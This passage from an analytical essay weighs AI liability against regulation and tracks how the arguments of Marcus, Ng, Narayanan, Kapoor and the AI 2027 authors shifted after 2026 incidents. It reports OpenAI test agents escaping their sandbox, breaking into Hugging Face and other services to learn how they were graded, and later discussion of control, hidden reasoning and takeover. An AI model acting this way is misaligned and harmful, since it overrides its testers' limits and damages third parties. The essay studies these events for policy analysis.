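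Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the precaution lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, which saves society $1 billion on average. If the company can pay at most $50 billion and has an even chance of losing in court, the precaution saves it only $25 million on average. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore refuse to spend $100 million on the precaution, although it is worth ten times that to everyone else. A government could make companies buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them, but that would be a new regulation, and no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

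Money also cannot undo some harms. Families of people who die in an epidemic may receive compensation, but they would rather the company had been careful. A verdict may come ten years later, after the company has gone bankrupt and the executives who took the risk have left.

Liability is therefore least effective against the largest disasters. Someone who is sure that AI will remain weak can comfortably rely on liability, but anyone who is unsure has to consider what would happen if AI became powerful.

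In September 2026 Sacks promoted an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, another technology investor, called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. Marcus replied on 17 September that he agreed about liability but that opposition to regulation did not follow from it, and he repeated his comparison with aviation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, aircraft, medicines and finance all have government standards, checks that companies meet them, investigation of incidents, and liability. Marcus also called liability "pointless" without regulation suited to AI.

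That is an exaggeration, since people can already sue over many defective products. But rules make lawsuits more effective. A safety standard helps a judge decide whether a developer was careless by describing what a careful one does. A duty to report incidents gives victims evidence they could not collect themselves. Senator Hawley asked in 2023 why lawsuits were not enough, but according to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

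Opponents of regulation also disagree about liability. Lonsdale wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, whereas Ng objects to making developers pay when others misuse their models. If lawmakers followed Ng on both liability and regulation, a developer would have little legal reason to make its models hard to misuse. SB 1047 was fairly close to what Lonsdale says he wants, because it would have required companies to take reasonable care and let the state sue those that did not.

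### Acting too early and acting too late

Opponents of new rules can accept that AI's weakness today is a poor guide to its strength in three years and still argue that the government should wait for signs of danger, then act on better information. Waiting is safe only if the first clear signs come early enough to pass a law and put it into effect before serious harm occurs. Even if dangerous AI is twenty years away, a law may come too late if those signs appear only six months before it.

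American lawmaking has been slow. California's first frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, and it was weaker than that bill. Congress has passed no comparable law in the three and a half years since Marcus and Altman testified. When a federal bill appeared in 2026, Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected it to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders also had doubts. By comparison, Mythos was released only eight months after Sacks's verdict on the pessimists.

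Presidents can move faster, and the executive order that Ng welcomed came within a few months of Mythos. But a government acting in a hurry has to improvise. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described the result in spring 2026 as regulation of model deployment, "sort of". Officials were controlling access to a powerful model without a law defining which models they could control or on what grounds. People who fear government overreach should dislike this even more than SB 1047, which at least set out its conditions in advance.

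Legislators can also write rules that apply only if the danger appears. Suppose Congress required a safety review only for models that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help. If LeCun is right about the limits of language models, none will ever meet the condition, and the rule will cost almost nothing beyond the tests. If he is wrong, the law will already be in place. A sceptic who is confident that AI will stay weak should find such a rule easy to accept.

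SB 1047 only partly worked this way. It covered models according to the computing power and money used to train them, so a developer who spent $100 million on a harmless model would still have had to write the plan and pay the auditors. If that cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of training, which the industry could survive. Ng feared the lawsuits more. But if models cannot help anyone do $500 million of damage, developers have little to fear from a law about such damage, unless courts blame them for disasters they did not cause. Anyone who expects ruinous lawsuits for any other reason must think models are dangerous enough to contribute to such disasters.

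A condition based on ability also has a drawback, because someone must test for the ability and the tests may be poor. Ng suggested an early warning for one danger, biological weapons. He expected drug companies to produce many cheap new cures before AI made such weapons much easier to build, because the companies have far more money and skill than terrorists. But new drugs, unlike weapons, spend years in trials, so the cures might come too late to serve as a warning.

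The best argument against early rules is that legislators may write a mistake into law and struggle to remove it. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations made some sense in 2023, when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. Developers have since learned to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and the threshold does not count that extra computation. If LeCun's preferred systems succeed, they may need a different measure. SB 53 kept the number but requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Lawmakers can go further and let a rule expire unless they renew it, though the rule may then lapse before it is needed.

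Disclosure is the least risky place to begin, because a badly drafted duty to publish test results creates some needless paperwork, while a bad ban can stop good research. Dario Amodei has defended starting with transparency laws and adding stricter ones once there is more evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this plan dangerously naive for someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two, since the evidence might arrive after the danger. The criticism does not apply to people who think powerful AI is decades away. By their own estimate they have time to collect the evidence, and they have no reason to oppose laws that would help collect it.

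## How each argument changes as AI becomes more capable

Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date, and arguments about safety rules that depend on those claims may then fail. Other arguments get stronger, because progress that makes AI more useful can also make it more dangerous. A simple model of the harm AI does in a year helps distinguish these arguments.

### Fewer errors and more harm

The yearly harm from an AI system's errors is the number of uses per year times the error rate times the average cost per error. In a hypothetical example, a system with ten million uses a year, an error rate of 2% and an average cost of $500 per error causes $100 million in harm. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and the improvement leads people to use the system 200 million times a year, the harm rises to $200 million. With use up twentyfold, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%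 to keep the harm at $100 million.

A rise in total harm does not by itself justify a restriction. If each use is worth $5 to the user, the early system does $100 million of harm for $50 million of benefit, and the later one does $200 million of harm for $1 billion of benefit. Most people would prefer the later system, unless its errors harm them and they never use it.

The model also needs a term for rare catastrophes. If *q* is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year and *D* is the damage it would do, the expected yearly harm is *N* × *e* × *c* + *q* × *D*. These figures are invented too:

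| | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from errors | $100 million | $200 million |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage from a catastrophe | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly harm from catastrophes | $1 million | $100 million |
| Total | $101 million | $300 million |

The same improvement can lower *e* and raise *q*. An AI agent that gives up at the first obstacle fails at many tasks but seldom does anything alarming. If it becomes better at finding other ways to continue, it finishes more tasks, but some of those ways may involve accessing someone else's computer without permission.

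The accident record would hardly show this change. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 99.99% of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, and 99% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. A regulator who counted only ordinary errors would think the system was getting steadily safer. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected harm from catastrophes would be $1 billion a year and the later system would not be worth having, but ten years would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time.

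### What progress does to each argument

Gary Marcus's argument from unreliability gets weaker if error rates fall faster than use grows, and the newest models do make some mistakes much less often than those of 2023. But people also give better systems more important work. A wrong answer does much more harm when an agency is deciding who receives disability payments than when a clerk is drafting an email, so the harm per error (*c*) can rise along with the number of uses (*N*). To show that Marcus is out of date, someone would have to measure both of these as well as the error rate, and a test measures only the error rate.

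If errors did become rare enough, he would have to rely more on the risk of catastrophe, as he did when he called for a pause in September 2026.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restrictions on AI are hard to enforce because models are easy to copy. Their argument gets stronger as cheap training and open-weight releases give more groups access to capable models. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is roughly the number of groups with a model times the small chance that each group causes one with it. A more capable model raises each group's chance, so each month of delay also prevents more expected harm. If the spread of a new model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, a four-month delay prevents about $33 million in expected harm. If it adds 1 in 100, the same delay prevents about $333 million.

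As AI becomes more capable, the case for a delay of a few months gets stronger. So does the case for resilience, since good backups reduce the damage whichever group attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities changes very little, because even a hundred break-ins would not supply a reference class for extinction.

The case for protecting consumers from false advertising becomes less urgent as products start to do what their sellers promise. But the worry about regulatory capture becomes more serious, because a permit to sell a powerful technology is worth more than one for a mediocre technology.

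The argument that AI is too weak to need special rules fails first. It depends on *q* being close to zero, and a single demonstration of a dangerous ability disproves the claim that no system has it, whereas a claim about average reliability can remain true despite thousands of impressive results. Andrew Ng, who had relied on AI being weak, rightly revised his position on hacking within months of seeing Mythos. Yann LeCun's argument that language models are the wrong route to superintelligence has not been disproved, but it no longer gives much reassurance about attacks on computers.

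### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, quotes the company as saying the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse such work. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but agents running on them got online and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

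According to a Reuters report that Platformer quotes, the agents began to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), the models had broken into four accounts on four services in all, and a company called Modal Labs said that an agent had reached its systems too.

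People have explained the incident as a dangerous new capability, as unreliable behaviour and as poor security. These explanations are compatible, and good behaviour and good security matter more as capability grows. The chance that a test ends in a break-in is roughly the chance that an agent tries something forbidden, times the chance that it has the skill to succeed, times the chance that nothing stops it. With invented figures of 1%, 10% and 10%, that is 1 in 10,000. If the agents become skilled enough to succeed nearly every time unless stopped, the chance rises to almost 1 in 1,000. To bring it back down, the company would have to make its agents about ten times less likely to try, or its barriers about ten times less likely to fail.

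Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face incident a turning point because it was the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* compares the attack to the work of a nation state, citing its thousands of separate actions and its use of a previously unknown software flaw. Explaining the attack by the AI's capability supports limits on developing or releasing the most capable models.

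Many security specialists blamed poor defences instead. A commentary that Willison (2026) recommends points out that Hugging Face runs strangers' models and code as part of its business, which gives attackers unusually many ways in. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. But Hugging Face's exposure explains only part of what happened, because the agents also got into other companies' services.

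Marcus blamed OpenAI's management. In late August he attacked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular account of the groups of agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations". In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth agreed that the agents had unexpectedly done bad things and that OpenAI's tests and sandboxes needed to be much better, but he thought Patel's language misled readers. Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, likewise gives a fairly mundane explanation of the "swarms" that had frightened people.

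A month later the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) called this the nightmare he had been predicting for three years. He wanted OpenAI to replace its management and compared the warnings to the Ford Pinto scandal of the 1970s, in which internal documents suggested that Ford had known about a dangerous fuel tank. He expected victims to use the warnings in court and win high damages.

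In the same post, Marcus wrote that the supposedly rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". That is hard to reconcile with his usual complaint that AI systems do not follow instructions. He could say that OpenAI trained the agents to get high scores and that they pursued them in ways it never intended. But then making the agents better at getting high scores would make the problem worse, and the remedy would be to train them differently or guard them better.

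Marcus's 2023 proposal to require approval before release has the same gap as LeCun's plan to regulate only the uses of AI, because neither would cover models still being tested.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

The September 2025 guide by Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar gap. It attributed AI's risks to deployment rather than development, but ten months later, models that were still being tested broke into another company's systems.

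In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed what AI researchers call jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

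Kapoor and Narayanan now distinguish alignment, which means training a model to have acceptable aims, from control, which means limiting what it can do if its aims turn out to be bad. Many AI safety researchers saw the July break-in as a failure of alignment and expect such failures to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good if companies spent it on control. They write that known methods would have stopped the break-in, but that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling more capable agents.

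This changes their policy as well as their diagnosis. They want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies organise themselves, so that the companies use the safety tools they have. They describe such standards as a key way to "pace the frontier", the phrase Anthropic's chief executive had used for slowing AI development. By their own test, these standards would not be very extraordinary, because the burden would fall on the companies responsible for the harm and the standards would respond to incidents that had already happened.

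Kapoor and Narayanan still believe that progress is continuous, and count the incidents as evidence for it. The agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, which suggests that warnings will come before disasters. But Hugging Face detected the attack and published its findings before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and a victim with weaker monitoring might not have noticed. The evidence is also biased, because people catch the agents that hide badly. A list of known incidents would look much the same whether or not other agents had hidden well.

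OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026). A warning is useful only if people act on it, and the company had ignored warnings from its own staff. That is a reason to want a regulator who can require changes.

### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports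 of mass attacks in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The AI models did their job well in this case, and the unreliable technology was PHP, which is ordinary software. But the same ability would have been dangerous if criminals had found the flaws first, and it becomes more dangerous as more people get models that can do such work. Someone who judged AI only by its mistakes would miss this danger and count the episode as a success.

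The PHP episode also tests Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of language models with fuzzers and similar bug-finding tools. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they asked why language models should require extraordinary measures if society had adjusted to those earlier tools. The episode supports their argument to the extent that defenders found the flaws first and repaired them. However, the older tools had evidently not led anyone to repair these flaws, even though PHP is one of the world's most widely used programming languages, so the new models added something important.

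By September, before the PHP flaws became public, Kapoor and Narayanan had become more worried. They thought AI agents might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that the evidence justified urgent action, though they were not certain. The PHP case does not settle whether agents will upset that balance. Five days without a reported mass attack is a short time, and large organisations that can restrict a website within hours are better prepared than a town council with no full-time technician for its website. In terms of the model, the quick repairs reduced both the chance of a catastrophe and the likely damage. They might have achieved much less if the leak had come a week earlier.

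### Agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* appeared the same month, and many readers treated the two as opposites. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had trouble finding a middle ground between them. They expect the main limits on AI's power to come from outside the technology, such as the time people need to test products and change institutions, so an AI that improved its own design would still face those limits.

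Later that year the two groups nonetheless wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The two groups disagree about what comes later. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think "strong AGI" will more likely than not arrive within a decade. They mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and predict that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

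Both groups agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists and would stop being one if strong AGI arrived in the next decade. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, so high test scores cannot show which group is right.

Their agreement on policy is more surprising. The article supports independent audits, whistleblower protection and a legal duty for frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. It also says that people should not let current AI systems control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, and should treat each system as possibly misaligned. They all consider rapid, secret AI self-improvement dangerous, and they want the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. A legislator could adopt all these policies without deciding how soon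 superintelligence will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo's group about how long control can work. Kokotajlo's group thinks that control without alignment may be enough for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes both their reliance on control and their willingness to give "speculative" risks a low priority. The Hugging Face incident does not settle this disagreement, because both groups expected ordinary controls to be able to stop an AI of that strength. A better test would be an agent escaping from a sandbox that competent engineers had built with the best known methods.

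### Evidence that would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the joint article that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view will have failed or will no longer be useful. This condition is clear, but a legislator who waited for it would learn that the world was no longer normal only after it had changed. They also consider themselves more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which is a more useful sign because it would come earlier.

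Even then they would keep part of their argument. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that people should take AI self-improvement seriously, but that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Their central claim, that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society, is also very hard to refute, and they acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological. Their prediction about the next 50 years of work is more informative because it could prove false.

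Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for self-improvement directly by regularly giving new AI agents long, messy research projects and seeing whether experts accept the results. The experts rejected the agents' first papers. If experts begin to accept later ones, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a reason to change their minds before strong AGI arrives. This test gives a better warning than a high score on questions with known answers, though it might miss a company that had made its research much faster without automating all of it.

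Kokotajlo's group have changed their forecasts in both directions. When *AI 2027* appeared, three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint article, those dates had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a good deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

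That estimate also matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because it concerns the development they named as a threat to their view, but it does not yet meet their condition. AI can make researchers much faster while people still choose the questions and judge the answers, and the work AI cannot do may then slow progress. If AI took over all the research and progress still did not accelerate, Kokotajlo's group would have to explain why, because their forecast differs from the normal-technology view in predicting that acceleration.

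Anyone could also test the two groups' views by asking AI to do simple errands such as booking a flight, though this test would take longer to settle. Kokotajlo's group think AI will probably stop failing unpredictably at such errands within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

Marcus took the Hugging Face incident as confirmation of his warnings. He has said that his proposed pause should end once companies have fixed their problems, but that doesn't specify how few errors would be acceptable. He could make the condition testable by naming a level of harm. For a medical chatbot, this might be the number of patients hospitalized each year because of bad advice, which depends on both how often the chatbot is wrong and how many people rely on it. If such hospitalizations fell while use grew, his argument from unreliability would weaken,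 even if the chatbot still gave some ridiculous answers.
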